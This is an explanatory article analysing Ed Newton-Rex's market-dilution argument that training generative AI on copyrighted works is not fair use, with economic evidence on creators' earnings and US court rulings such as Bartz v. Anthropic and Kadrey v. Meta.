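# Ed Newton-Rex's market-dilution argument against fair use for AI training

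## What does Newton-Rex argue, and how does he use the four fair-use factors?

Ed Newton-Rex, a British composer and technology entrepreneur, argues that AI companies infringe copyright in the United States when they train generative models on creative works without permission. These models produce text, images, music or other content, and developers build them by training on very large collections of existing works. Many developers hold that the American doctrine of fair use allows them to do this without permission. Newton-Rex disagrees, chiefly because the finished models can produce works that compete with those in the training data, an argument he made in 2023. A broad form of this argument is now called "market dilution". The label became prominent in 2025, when a federal judge singled out the argument as perhaps the best one open to rights holders, as Publishers Weekly reported in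 *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors Revenge*.

Newton-Rex has worked in the AI industry and also composes choral music, which Boosey & Hawkes publishes. In 2010 he began writing a program that composed music, and in 2012 he founded Jukedeck, a London company whose website made royalty-free tracks to order. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, bought Jukedeck in 2019, and he then ran ByteDance's European AI lab, according to his biography on the podcast Keen On America. In 2022 he joined Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. In September 2023 his audio team released Stable Audio, a music generator that was trained on licensed music and shared revenue with the rights holders. He resigned two months later, and in January 2024 he launched Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI companies that do not train on copyrighted work without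 a licence.

Newton-Rex resigned after Stability AI argued in a submission to the US Copyright Office, the federal agency that administers copyright, that AI development was fair use. The office had invited comments on generative AI, and the company's 23-page response called AI development a "transformative, and socially-beneficial use" of existing content. In *Why I just resigned from my job in generative AI*, Newton-Rex wrote that he had been unable to change the prevailing view at the company and could not agree with it.

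### Why training raises a copyright question

An author's copyright includes the exclusive right to authorise copies of the work, and training makes copies. Software called a scraper collects files from the web, and the developer then stores and processes them, so several copies exist before the model produces anything. Newton-Rex (2024) cited a Mozilla Foundation survey of 47 large language models released between 2019 and 2023 in his October TED talk, *How AI Models Steal Creative Work*. Developers had trained 64% of the models partly on Common Crawl, a huge scrape of the web that includes newspaper articles, and had disclosed too little about another 21% to show whether they had used it.

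This copying happens regardless of what the model later produces. Brauneis (2024), in *Copyright and the Training of Humans and Machines*, therefore expected the American lawsuits to depend on whether fair use justifies the training copies when the output is not substantially similar to any training work, and so does not itself infringe.

Fair use permits some copying of copyrighted works without permission. Parody, the example Newton-Rex gave in his talk, is a standard case. Because fair use is a defence, the AI company carries the burden of proof, as the Hudson Institute points out. Congress listed four factors in section 107 of the Copyright Act, and judges apply them case by case. With some explanation added to the list in IPWatchdog's *'Artificially Intelligent' Economics of Fair Use* (2025), they are:

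1. The purpose and character of the use. Judges look at whether the use is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original's.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. A novel or a song gets more protection than a factual text.
3. The amount and substantiality of the portion used, measured against the whole work.
4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

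Congress set no formula for weighing the four fair-use factors. In 2025 a federal judge in Delaware decided a case between the publisher Thomson Reuters and Ross, a start-up that had trained a legal research tool on Thomson Reuters' material. He found that the purpose of the use and its market effect favoured Thomson Reuters, while the nature of the material and the amount taken favoured Ross. He gave purpose and market effect more weight and ruled for Thomson Reuters, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*.

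### Three kinds of market harm

"Market effect" can mean several kinds of loss. For example, a composer might license background music to television producers. If a producer prompts a model, gets something very close to one of her tracks and uses it instead of paying her, that is direct substitution. Market dilution occurs when thousands of producers use models to generate new tracks in the same mood, with none of her melody in them, and so much cheap background music becomes available that her own tracks earn less. She might also count lost licensing fees, which are what the AI company would have paid for permission to train on her music.

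Lawyers separate these three kinds of harm because each raises different objections. Sag (2026) disputes all three in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, a written argument the law professor submitted to the court in the OpenAI litigation as a non-party. He denies that substitution causes any harm, denies that copyright owners can control a market for transformative uses, and argues that individual rights are poorly suited to collective harms as speculative as dilution.

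Newton-Rex uses the word "compete" rather than these categories, and it covers both near-copies and entirely new tracks. But his argument does not require the output to copy anything, and most of his examples are new works that serve the same purpose as old ones. Lawyers call this dilution. The remedy he proposes is a licence, which has more to do with lost licensing fees than with dilution.

### The argument step by step

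In the resignation letter the legal argument takes three sentences. With the support that he added later, it has five steps:

1. AI companies copy creative works without permission in order to train models.
2. One of the fair-use factors is the effect of the copying on the potential market for the copied work, or on its value.
3. The models can make works that compete with the works in the training data, and can do it quickly and on a huge scale.
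4. This competition harms the market for the original works.
5. So the copying is not fair use.

In the TED talk, Newton-Rex illustrated the third step with examples. A language model trained on short stories can write short stories, an image model trained on stock photographs can make stock images, and a music model trained on television music can make more of it. He estimated that some image generators make two and a half million images a day and that song generators make ten songs a second, or 864,000 a day. In *A Q&A with AI regulator Ed Newton-Rex*, an email interview with Aversano, he said that a model trained on all the world's production music, the ready-made tracks that film and television companies license, could replace the demand for nearly all of it. No human composer could do that. His argument therefore depends largely on scale, because a machine that can write a catalogue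 of music in an afternoon might change what existing catalogues are worth, while one new competitor hardly would.

In his letter, Newton-Rex went straight from saying that models can make competing works to concluding that the copying is not fair use. He only later offered evidence, such as reports of artists losing income.

There is also a gap between the first step and the third, because the copying happens during training and the competition comes later, from the output. A training copy never reaches a customer, so it takes no sales from anyone. Newton-Rex therefore needs judges to consider what the company made with the copy. He gets some support from a federal appeals court, which upheld the ruling against Ross in September 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, reads that decision as depending on what the model was for. However, Ross had built a rival to the product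 it copied from, which competed with that product much more closely than a general chatbot competes with a novel.

Newton-Rex told his TED audience that companies that license their data will end up with models just as capable as the others. If so, a licensed music model such as Stable Audio will compete with composers about as hard as an unlicensed one. Composers whose work is used without a licence then lose the payment and the chance to refuse, and a sceptic could say that the harm from unlicensed copying is really lost licensing fees. Newton-Rex could answer that the chance to refuse is what matters, because it lets an owner keep her work out of a model that will compete with it, or charge a price that reflects the damage.

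### From "can compete" to "competes"

Newton-Rex has repeated the argument many times since 2023, and his wording has become stronger. In the letter, he wrote that models "can clearly be used to create works that compete" with their training data. In 2024, he told Aversano that many models "can and do compete". In his TED talk that October, he said the competition was "inevitable" because the models are so quick and easy to use, and that it was already happening. He also called fair use a "narrow exception" that could not cover the "mass exploitation" of creative work.

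Newton-Rex was even blunter in 2025. In *Creators Are Losing the AI Copyright Battle. We Have to Keep Fighting*, a column for The Hollywood Reporter, Newton-Rex (2025) described AI companies as training "models that compete with those creators". In an interview that May, he called the companies' current practices unethical and illegal, according to Music Publishers Canada's *An interview with Ed Newton-Rex* (2025). Publishers Weekly reported that he told a Washington forum the same year that AI-generated content "directly competes" with the people whose work was used to train the models.

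The letter describes works competing with other works, but the later statements describe models competing with creators. The difference matters because the fourth factor concerns "the potential market for or value of the copyrighted work", and an illustrator can lose commissions while her existing pictures sell as well as before. Losing commissions harms her, but it is less clear that it harms the market for the pictures the developer copied. The letter's version is closer to the statute, so a lawyer making the argument in court would do well to use it.

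The word "potential" in the statute helps Newton-Rex because he doesn't have to show that sales have already collapsed if he can show that they probably will. But "can compete" describes only an ability, which isn't enough to show that sales will probably fall.

Newton-Rex made a new point in the Washington speech, saying that some creators have stopped publishing online because they expect AI companies to take their work and compete with them. He called this "disincentivizing publishing" and the opposite of what copyright is for. This is the nearest he comes to explaining why competition from works that copy nothing should matter in copyright law. If the prospect of that competition stops people from publishing, the public loses the works that copyright exists to encourage.

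When Newton-Rex gave the TED talk, about 30 lawsuits were pending and no court had ruled. By June 2026 rights holders had filed more than 100, according to the Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, and several judges had ruled on fair use, though they did not all agree. Newton-Rex did not soften his public wording. In March 2026 he organised a protest in which thousands of authors put their names to an empty book, and he told the press that generative AI "competes with the people whose work it is trained on" (The Guardian, *Thousands of authors publish 'empty' book in protest over AI*, 2026). He was addressing the British government, though, and fair use is an American doctrine.

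### His use of each factor

Newton-Rex expressly argues only the fourth factor. In both the letter and the interview with Aversano, he gives it as his reason for thinking that training is not fair use. Many of his other remarks bear on the other three factors, but the connection to the statute is an inference that he does not make himself.

Newton-Rex does not argue the first factor directly. He quoted Stability AI's claim that its use was transformative but did not answer it. He often mentions the size and wealth of the AI companies, which would count as evidence of commercial purpose. His examples of training on short stories to generate short stories could also support an argument that the output has the same purpose as the input. The Hudson Institute makes that argument outright and doubts that training is transformative. Charlesworth (2025), writing in a Vanderbilt law journal, adds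 that in the earlier technology cases that AI companies rely on, the copier was not trying to profit from the authors' expression, whereas generative AI companies are. Sag, by contrast, regards the commercial motive as close to irrelevant when a use is highly transformative, and two federal judges in California held in June 2025 that training language models is transformative. Because Newton-Rex does not contest that point, his argument has to succeed even if training is transformative.

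Newton-Rex has said less that bears on the second factor. In Washington, Publishers Weekly reported, he contrasted music and writing with the protein structures behind AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The Trichordist took a headline from his line making the same point, *You don't need to train on novels and pop songs*. Novels and songs are creative works, so the second factor should favour their owners. But Newton-Rex was responding to the claim that society must accept unlicensed training to get the scientific benefits of AI, rather than addressing this factor. The factor also usually has little effect on the outcome, and the judge in the Ross case ranked it among the less important ones.

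Newton-Rex's complaint that companies scrape as much as they can fits the third factor badly, because that factor concerns how much of a given work the copier took. A company could in principle scrape a billion works and take only one line from each. His case would be helped more by the fact that developers typically copy whole works. His remark in the TED talk about "multiple copies along the way" comes close to this point, but he made it as part of a reply to the comparison between machine training and human learning.

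Charlesworth argues that all four factors weigh against AI companies. Her case relies partly on the tendency of models to reproduce the works in their training data, which Newton-Rex's argument does not depend on.

### The moral argument

Halfway through the letter, Newton-Rex set the law aside. Fair use "wasn't designed with generative AI in mind", he wrote, and training in this way is "to me, wrong". He argued that society has arranged the economics of the arts so that creators depend on copyright for a living, and very rich companies are now using their work without permission to make things that can take that living away.

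He told Aversano that creators have always worked within an implicit social contract, in which they accept that other people will learn from what they publish. He said they never agreed to supply large corporations with the means to build competing products. The Statement on AI Training, an open letter he launched in October 2024, makes a similar moral claim. It calls unlicensed training a "major, unjust threat" to livelihoods and does not mention fair use. About 11,000 creators had signed by launch day and nearly 50,000 by the Washington speech. His language of theft, including in the subtitle of his book *The Intelligence Heist* (due out in May 2027), is also moral rather than legal, since American law treats copyright infringement and theft as different wrongs.

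In the letter, Newton-Rex called himself a supporter of generative AI, but he objects to training it on people's work without their permission.

Newton-Rex's moral argument could still hold if every American court rejected his legal one, since a practice can be lawful and still unfair. Both arguments assume that AI models compete with creators, so evidence that models do creators little damage would weaken both, though the moral point about consent would remain. His remark about what fair use was designed for also helps his opponents. They can argue that if the doctrine was not made for this technology, Congress should decide what to do about it, and judges should not stretch the fourth factor to cover a harm that nobody had in mind. Newton-Rex also wants legislators to act, and told Aversano that they were moving too slowly.

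### Three steps that need testing

Newton-Rex's legal argument depends on three inferences, each of which could fail separately. One is that because models can compete with creative works, they reduce what those works earn. Economists would have to settle whether this is true, and it may be true of stock music but not of literary novels.

He then assumes that the loss counts under copyright law. Every new song competes with older ones, but its composer owes the older composers nothing if she copied none of their expression. The main legal dispute is whether this changes when a company copies the older songs to build a machine that writes the new one. Two federal judges in the same California district reached opposite views on this within days of each other in June 2025, as Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* describes.

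Last, Newton-Rex draws his conclusion about fair use from the fourth factor alone. AI Central's *A Contradictory Ruling on Copyright* objects that the Supreme Court has held since 1994 that no single factor controls. This is a good objection to his letter, which mentions only the fourth factor. It is weaker against a version of the argument in which market harm is severe enough to outweigh the other factors. According to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025), the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta*, one of the June 2025 cases, suggested that dilution can defeat fair use even when the use is highly transformative.

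## Do AI models reduce what creators earn from the works they trained on?

In his 2024 TED talk, Newton-Rex offered four pieces of evidence that AI already takes income from creators: one artist's falling income, a film-maker's plans, a chart position and some figures on freelance writing. None of them measures what existing works earn. Later studies by economists provide better evidence, and most suggest that human creators do worse where AI output is plentiful. The losses vary widely between markets, and none of these studies isolates the effect of training without permission.

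### The examples Newton-Rex gives

Kelly McKernan, an artist in Nashville, lived for ten years on sales of their work. In 2022 the developer of a popular image model trained it on a dataset that included this work, and many users typed McKernan's name into prompts to get pictures in that style. Newton-Rex told his audience that McKernan's income then fell by 33% "almost overnight". The timing fits his explanation that the model caused the loss, but the income could have fallen for other reasons, and he did not compare McKernan with similar artists whose work stayed out of the dataset. McKernan also has a stake in the dispute, having sued Stability AI and Midjourney with two other artists in January 2023. Even if Newton-Rex is right about the cause, the case is unusual because users asked for McKernan by name. That is closer to direct substitution than to market dilution, which can hurt an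 artist whom no user has heard of.

The film-maker Ram Gopal Varma said he would use AI music in all his future projects. Composers he might have hired lose commissions, but his plans don't show that existing soundtracks earn less. An AI song reached number 48 in the German chart, which shows that a fair number of people will listen to AI music. It pushed other songs down a place, but a chart only ranks songs, so it can't show whether people listened to less human music overall.

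The freelance figures come from Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. In the TED talk, Newton-Rex said that generative AI had reduced demand for freelance writing by 8%, and by 18% for what Upwork called "lower-value tasks". Publishers Weekly, reporting his Washington speech the next year, instead linked the 18% to "more complex" writing and added an 18% fall in graphic design posts. The TED version is probably right, because Upwork wrote in *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace* (2025) that its earlier research had found AI replacing "lower-value, more rudimentary work" in writing and translation.

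Upwork also drew a much more positive conclusion than the figures Newton-Rex chose would suggest. Hardacre's *Upwork Publishes Study on Impact of GenAI on Workforce* summarises what appears to be the same white paper, which covers 2021 to the third quarter of 2023. Upwork reported more job posts and higher spending per new contract across the platform, and even writing and translation earnings rose, by less than 2%. Fewer small jobs and more large ones could produce both sets of figures. However, Upwork makes its money from freelance contracts, so it has a reason to present the market as healthy.

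### Freelance work

Academic studies of freelance platforms found larger losses than Upwork did. *Who Is AI Replacing?*, published in Management Science, compared posts for writing and coding jobs with posts for jobs that need more manual work. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, writing and coding posts had fallen by 21% relative to the manual ones. Image generators led to a 17% drop in posts for image work. According to The Decoder, the study covered about 1.4 million listings, and writing posts alone fell by about 30%. The jobs that remained were more complex and paid better.

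The damage seems to extend beyond low-paid work. Researchers writing for Brookings found that freelancers in occupations exposed to AI had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings after new AI tools came out in 2022, and that experienced freelancers were hit especially hard. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, a release on the published study, reports the steepest declines among high earners. By contrast, the Oxford Internet Institute reports that net demand for freelancers rose after ChatGPT's launch because clients wanted new skills such as chatbot development, even though demand for writing and translation fell.

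*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 verified professional visual artists, who reported overwhelmingly negative effects from generative AI, including fewer job opportunities. Most respondents strongly opposed using generative AI, which may have influenced their answers.

All of this concerns jobs rather than sales of existing works, so it supports Newton-Rex's moral argument about livelihoods better than his legal one.

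### Stock images and illustration

Stock images offer a more direct test because researchers could observe sales of finished works. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest stock-image platforms. In December 2022 it began accepting AI images if sellers labelled them, but it excluded them from some categories, partly because of legal worries about brand names. This let the researchers compare categories that admitted AI images with those that did not. Every image on the platform has the same price, so competition can reduce the number of sales but not the price of each.

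*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026), which has the newest estimates, finds that total sales rose by 82%, while sales of non-AI images fell by 28% and the number of active artists making them fell by 29%. The 2025 version estimated the rise in total sales at 39%, so the exact size of the growth is uncertain, but both versions find that buyers treat AI images as substitutes for other images.

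This is the best support for Newton-Rex's factual claim. But the sales rate of non-AI images fell by only 5%, so much of the drop in sales may come from artists who left or produced less, rather than from each picture selling worse. The 5% may be more relevant to the fourth fair use factor than the total drop. The comparison could also exaggerate the effect if artists moved into the categories that excluded AI.

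*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* reports a similar decline among illustrators on Pixiv, a platform for anime- and manga-style art. After the launch of a prominent image generator, illustrators who had not adopted AI as a main tool posted significantly less, and their posts attracted fewer bookmarks. Comic artists were less affected, perhaps because a comic needs a consistent style from one panel to the next. Bookmarks measure attention, which only sometimes leads to income.

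### Books

The judge in Kadrey complained in 2025 that he had no real evidence of dilution in the book market. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues looked for such evidence in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026). They ran an AI detector over the full text of 14,419 genre novels self-published on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, and matched the results to daily sales. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the sample but earned 11.3% of the revenue in their first months on sale. But their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026.

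The study's sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it starts with one quarter's releases and is bound to grow quickly. The 19.2-fold growth in the number of titles selling in a quarter and the 8.9-fold growth in revenue are therefore its least useful figures. It is fairer to compare each book's revenue from pre-orders and its first 90 days on sale. By that measure, books with no detected AI text earned less in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genre groups. In the eighth, fantasy, supernatural and horror, their revenue per book rose by 35%. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that AI reached that group latest and least, which makes a general slump in the market a less likely explanation for the declines elsewhere.

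They describe their results as associations and do not claim to prove causation. Fantasy may have boomed for other reasons, and the human authors who self-published in 2025 may differ from those of 2023. The evidence also does not fully match the legal question, because a novel from 2025 was not in the training data of a model finished in 2024. Its disappointing sales show harm to books of the same kind, but not necessarily to the books that developers copied. Sales of older titles would be better evidence of harm to those books.

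Another large study is more reassuring about human authors. Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026) covers a random sample of more than 333,000 Amazon e-books from 2020 to 2025, and all 479,000 releases in eight smaller categories from 2008 on. It uses the number of reader ratings to estimate how widely each book is read. Monthly releases roughly tripled between 2022 and late 2025. In the newest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, more than half of the 2025 releases contain AI text, but people read those books less. Authors who were active before the boom have kept up their output of books without AI.

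An earlier abstract went further, stating that AI "has not displaced authors active prior to LLMs" (Reimers and Waldfogel). But an author can write as many novels as before and earn less from each, so the two book studies may both be right. The estimated gain for readers has shrunk. The January version suggested that AI could eventually raise the benefit readers get from books by a quarter to a half, but NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) gives roughly 5 to 10%, and the latest abstract calls the gain modest.

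Most AI books compete through their numbers, but AI work can also compete by appealing more to consumers. In the experimental market in *Creative destruction* (2026), consumers were willing to pay more for AI-designed games than for games by amateurs and professionals. This premium was smaller when they knew that AI had designed the game, but the reduction was not statistically significant.

### Music streaming

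Music has seen the most dramatic influx of AI-generated work, but so far there is little sign that it has caused large losses. The French streaming service Deezer, which uses software to detect tracks made entirely by AI, receives about 90,000 of them a day, and on the busiest days of June 2026 they made up more than half of new uploads, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, a Hungarian news report. Yet these tracks drew only 1 to 3% of streams. Deezer estimated that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, typically fake plays meant to collect royalties, and it doesn't pay royalties on fraudulent streams. At that rate of fraud, AI tracks with 3% of all streams would account for less than 0.5% of the streams that earn royalties.

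Deezer's figures may understate the problem elsewhere, because the company tries to keep AI music away from listeners. It has excluded more than 42 million AI tracks from its recommendations, according to its announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Yet *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reported that 57% of users have fully AI-generated tracks in their playlists, while 74% of the streaming users surveyed thought they had none. Streaming data also omit production music, the market where Newton-Rex expects the most damage, because a television producer who generates a backing track doesn't upload it to Deezer.

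### How much of the loss comes from unlicensed training?

The studies measure competition from AI output in general. Isolating the effect of unlicensed copying would require knowing how much creators would have lost if every developer had trained only on licensed work.

An invented example shows how different the two losses can be. A streaming service divides a $1 million royalty pool in proportion to streams. Human musicians get 100 million streams, and one artist gets 1 million of them. AI tracks then add 25 million streams, and the pool does not grow. Suppose 20 million of the AI streams would have come anyway, from models trained on licensed music.

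| Situation | Total streams | The artist earns |
|---|---|---|
| No AI tracks | 100 million | $10,000 |
| AI tracks from licensed models only | 120 million | $8,333 |
| All AI tracks | 125 million | $8,000 |

Generative AI costs the artist $2,000, but unlicensed training accounts for only $333 of that. The artist would have lost the other $1,667 even if every developer had paid for its data. The artist may also have missed out on a licence fee, which is a separate loss. If AI tracks attracted enough new subscribers to raise the pool to $1.25 million, the artist would earn $10,000 again.

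The result depends on the 20 million figure, and none of the studies provides a real-world equivalent. Goldberg and Lam, for example, do not separate images by whether the model that made them was trained on licensed data. Newton-Rex expects licensed models to be just as capable as unlicensed ones, which suggests that the figure should be high. Licensed competitors already exist, including his own Stable Audio. Kerr's *ElevenLabs and the new logic of licensed AI music* describes another, a music marketplace that ElevenLabs has built on deals with the rights organisations Merlin and Kobalt.

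In the TED talk, Newton-Rex did not address the harm that licensed models could do. He said that with licensing, AI and human creativity could coexist "symbiotically", and he mentioned companies that share revenue with the owners of their training data. Such payments would compensate creators for competition without reducing it. He conceded that licensing "will slow you down in the short term", which offers a partial answer because a delay would postpone the competition. If the sums in the example are annual and licensing had delayed all the AI tracks by a year, the artist would have kept the full $2,000 for that year.

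*Is GenAI Content Creation Fair Use?*, the Marketing Science Institute's summary of the stock-image research, offers another possible answer. It argues that copyright protection could reduce the crowding-out of human work by making AI content more expensive to produce. The unlicensed share of the harm would then be larger than $333, by an amount that depends on the price of the licences. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, make a legal argument instead. They accept that competition without copying is not infringement, but say the wrong lies in the "massive upstream copying" that made the competing books possible. Their argument explains what caused the harm only if developers could not have built similar models with permission.

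Paying creators for training data could increase the competition they face from AI. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) modeled a platform that sells the work of two creators, one better than the other, alongside the output of an AI trained on both. If the platform doesn't pay for training data, it has to price the creators' work so that the weaker creator still makes sales, or she would leave and take her data with her. If it does pay, it can raise the price of the creators' work and let the AI take all the weaker creator's customers, because her share of the AI revenue is enough to keep her on the platform. Both creators are better off in the model than they would be without payment, although the weaker one no longer sells any work.

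This result depends on creators being able to withdraw their data, which gives them bargaining power even when they are not paid. Illustrators have no such power once a developer has scraped their pictures from the web, so the model fits a stock-image platform better than it fits the training that Newton-Rex objects to.

Licensing compensates creators only if the money reaches them. The American Federation of Musicians complains that record labels are making deals with AI developers without paying the session musicians who played on the recordings, according to The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid*. A session musician left out of such a deal competes with a licensed model but gets none of the licence money.

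## Have courts and the US government accepted the argument?

The Copyright Office and one federal judge have accepted that market dilution can count against fair use. Another federal judge has rejected the idea, and the Justice Department has argued against it in court. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have ruled against an AI developer because of market dilution.

### The Copyright Office report

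The inquiry that led to Newton-Rex's resignation drew more than 10,000 comments. On 9 May 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of the part of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that deals with training. The office admitted that dilution was "uncharted territory" but concluded that the fourth factor covers it, because the statute refers to any "effect" on the potential market.

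The office thought that the speed and scale of AI output create "a serious risk of diluting markets" for works like those in the training data. Authors would face more competition for sales, and readers would find it harder to discover their books. The office reasoned that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that developers used for training.

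The office applied the same reasoning to the royalty pools of streaming services. It cited a musician whom prosecutors accuse of making more than $10 million by faking streams of AI songs. This is weak evidence of dilution because the alleged scheme used fake listeners. The office also counted imitation of an artist's style as a possible market harm, although copyright does not protect style as such. That would cover imitations made by putting an artist's name in a prompt, as users did with Kelly McKernan's.

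Newton-Rex sent comments to the inquiry, but the office did not cite them in its pages on dilution, where it relied on groups such as the Copyright Alliance and Universal Music. It did cite him on licensing, including his suggestion that small AI companies could share revenue with rights holders instead of paying upfront.

The US Copyright Office accepted that some unlicensed training could be lawful. It expected non-commercial research to be fair use if the output reproduces no part of the works. It thought a fair use defence would probably fail for a developer who copies expressive works from pirate sites to generate competing content when licences are reasonably available. Many uses fall between these two, and the office left judges to weigh the fair use factors.

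Judges can adopt the office's reasoning if they find it persuasive, but they do not have to follow it. The office promised a final version of its report "in the near future" and expected no substantive changes. HHR Art Law (2025) noted in July that no final version had appeared since the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, and that the report might not become the office's policy.

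### Judge Alsup and the schoolchildren

The two California rulings of June 2025 came two days apart. Both were summary judgments, which judges grant without a trial when the evidence leaves no factual dispute that could affect the outcome.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the maker of the Claude models. Judge William Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative", Publishers Weekly reported. He held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to keep permanently was not.

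The authors also argued that the models would produce a flood of competing works. Alsup replied that they might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works", as Law360 reported. In his view, the Copyright Act is not concerned with this kind of competition. He also found that the training copies "did not and will not displace demand" for the authors' books, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*.

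The authors did not allege that Claude's output infringed their copyright, so Alsup was considering the kind of competition that Newton-Rex describes. He rejected the argument as a matter of law, so better evidence of lost sales would probably not have helped the authors.

### Judge Chhabria's answer

Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books. Meta had downloaded the books from shadow libraries, websites that distribute pirated copies.

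Chhabria agreed with Alsup that the training was highly transformative but called the comparison with schoolchildren "inapt". He argued that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate "countless competing works" in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He accused Alsup of "blowing off the most important factor in the fair use analysis".

His own reasoning was that copyright exists to preserve people's incentive to create. If a reader buys an AI romance novel instead of a human one, the human author loses a sale even if the AI novel copies nothing. He thought courts could ignore such losses in the past because a typical case involved one new work that was somewhat similar to an older one, and a single rival seldom does much damage. Because a language model can generate millions of rivals, he expected dilution to defeat fair use in many cases, however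 transformative the training is.

He allowed that non-profit training for medical research or national security might be fair use despite some dilution, and that authors whose books face little competition from AI might lose their cases.

### What decided the Kadrey case

Chhabria nevertheless ruled for Meta, because the authors had hardly argued dilution. They argued mainly that they had lost licence fees, which he held they had no legal right to, and that Llama could reproduce their text. Neither side's expert had got Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of their books.

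The authors did not mention dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment. Their only evidence of it was a brief passage in an expert's report about AI books "flooding Amazon". Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books in the period shortly afterwards.

Meta won on the fourth factor, and therefore won the case, because of that lack of evidence. Chhabria stressed that his ruling affected only these thirteen authors and did not make Meta's training lawful in general. He also admitted that his conclusion about market harm "may be in significant tension with reality".

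The outcome did not depend on his view that dilution counts in law, since Meta would have won on this evidence either way. Goodwin classifies his remarks on dilution as what lawyers call dicta, which other judges are free to ignore. They would not have to follow the rest of the ruling either, because one federal trial judge's decision does not bind another.

Still, the comments are a good guide to how Chhabria would treat a better-prepared case. He wrote that he would have had to let a jury decide the fourth factor if the authors had presented "any evidence" of dilution that jurors could use in their favour.

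The ruling also shows that the burden of proof helps creators less than it seems to. Meta had to justify its copying, and Chhabria accepted that the company had not ruled out future harm. But once Meta had produced some evidence that sales were unaffected, the authors needed evidence of their own, and Newton-Rex's claim that models "can" compete would not have been enough.

### The evidence Chhabria wanted

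Chhabria listed four questions that the authors had left unanswered:

1. Can Llama itself write books that would compete, or will it be able to soon? Reports about AI books in general do not show this, because a developer could stop its model from writing anything as long as a book.
2. Which AI books compete with the plaintiffs' books? A flood of romance novels may not affect Silverman's memoir or another plaintiff's non-fiction book about domestic violence.
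3. How many sales do the plaintiffs' books lose, and is the loss likely to grow?
4. How much smaller would the threat be if developers could not copy the books?

The study of Amazon novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues published the following year helps answer the third question, but only for genre fiction in general, so an author would still need figures for her own books.

On the fourth question, which is the hardest, Chhabria wrote that the right comparison is with a world where developers had not trained language models on copyrighted books. He presumed that a model trained only on public-domain books would be much worse at writing.

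This comparison is more favourable to creators than one with licensed models. In the invented streaming example, unlicensed training accounted for only $333 of the artist's $2,000 loss. If nobody could train on copyrighted music, most of the licensed models would not exist either, so the copying could account for nearly all of the $2,000.

However, Chhabria also predicted that developers who lose on fair use will pay for licences. If so, they would still release similar models, which would compete with the same authors. A defendant could use this prediction to argue that courts should compare the market harm from an unlicensed model with the harm a licensed one would cause.

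### The books most at risk

Chhabria expected dilution to affect some kinds of writing much more than others:

| Kind of work | Effect he expected |
|---|---|
| News and magazine articles | Possibly large losses |
| Practical non-fiction, such as gardening guides | Possibly large losses |
| Romance and spy novels | Possibly large losses for the typical book |
| Biographies | Losses for lesser-known lives of Lyndon B. Johnson, but perhaps not for Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* |
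| Memoirs and autobiographies | Unclear, because people read them for the sake of who wrote them |
| Literary classics and books by very well-known authors | Probably little |

He thought news was especially exposed because its readers mainly want a clear and accurate account of events, while readers of novels also care about style and character, and may care more that a person wrote the book. But he said his broader remarks rested largely on a general understanding of AI, so these are informed guesses rather than findings.

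Chhabria also wrote that AI books probably wouldn't hurt sales of Agatha Christie's novels but could keep "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed. This risk to new writers explains why dilution might reduce the incentive to write, but it fits the fourth factor less well, because a novelist who has not yet published has no book in the training data.

### Is training a model like teaching a child?

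The Copyright Office had rejected the comparison with human learning a month before Alsup used it. It pointed out that fair use does not excuse everything people do to learn. A student who wants to read every book in the library has to borrow or buy them, and cannot copy them all. The office added that people remember what they read imperfectly and filter it through their own personalities, while training involves perfect copies and produces a model that can create "at superhuman speed and scale".

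Newton-Rex gave similar replies in 2024. He pointed out that training makes copies and that creators had never agreed to it, and his production music example adds the point about scale.

Like the office's library example, the point about copies explains why an AI company needs a defence at all, but it doesn't rebut Alsup's view on whether the later competition matters. Newton-Rex's point about what creators agreed to doesn't rebut it either, because fair use exists for copying without the owner's agreement.

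The best reply to Alsup, and the one Chhabria relied on, is scale. A defender of Alsup could say that schools also produce many competing writers and nobody thinks this harms copyright. But each pupil takes years to teach and then writes slowly, so the competition grows gradually and still takes a lot of work to produce.

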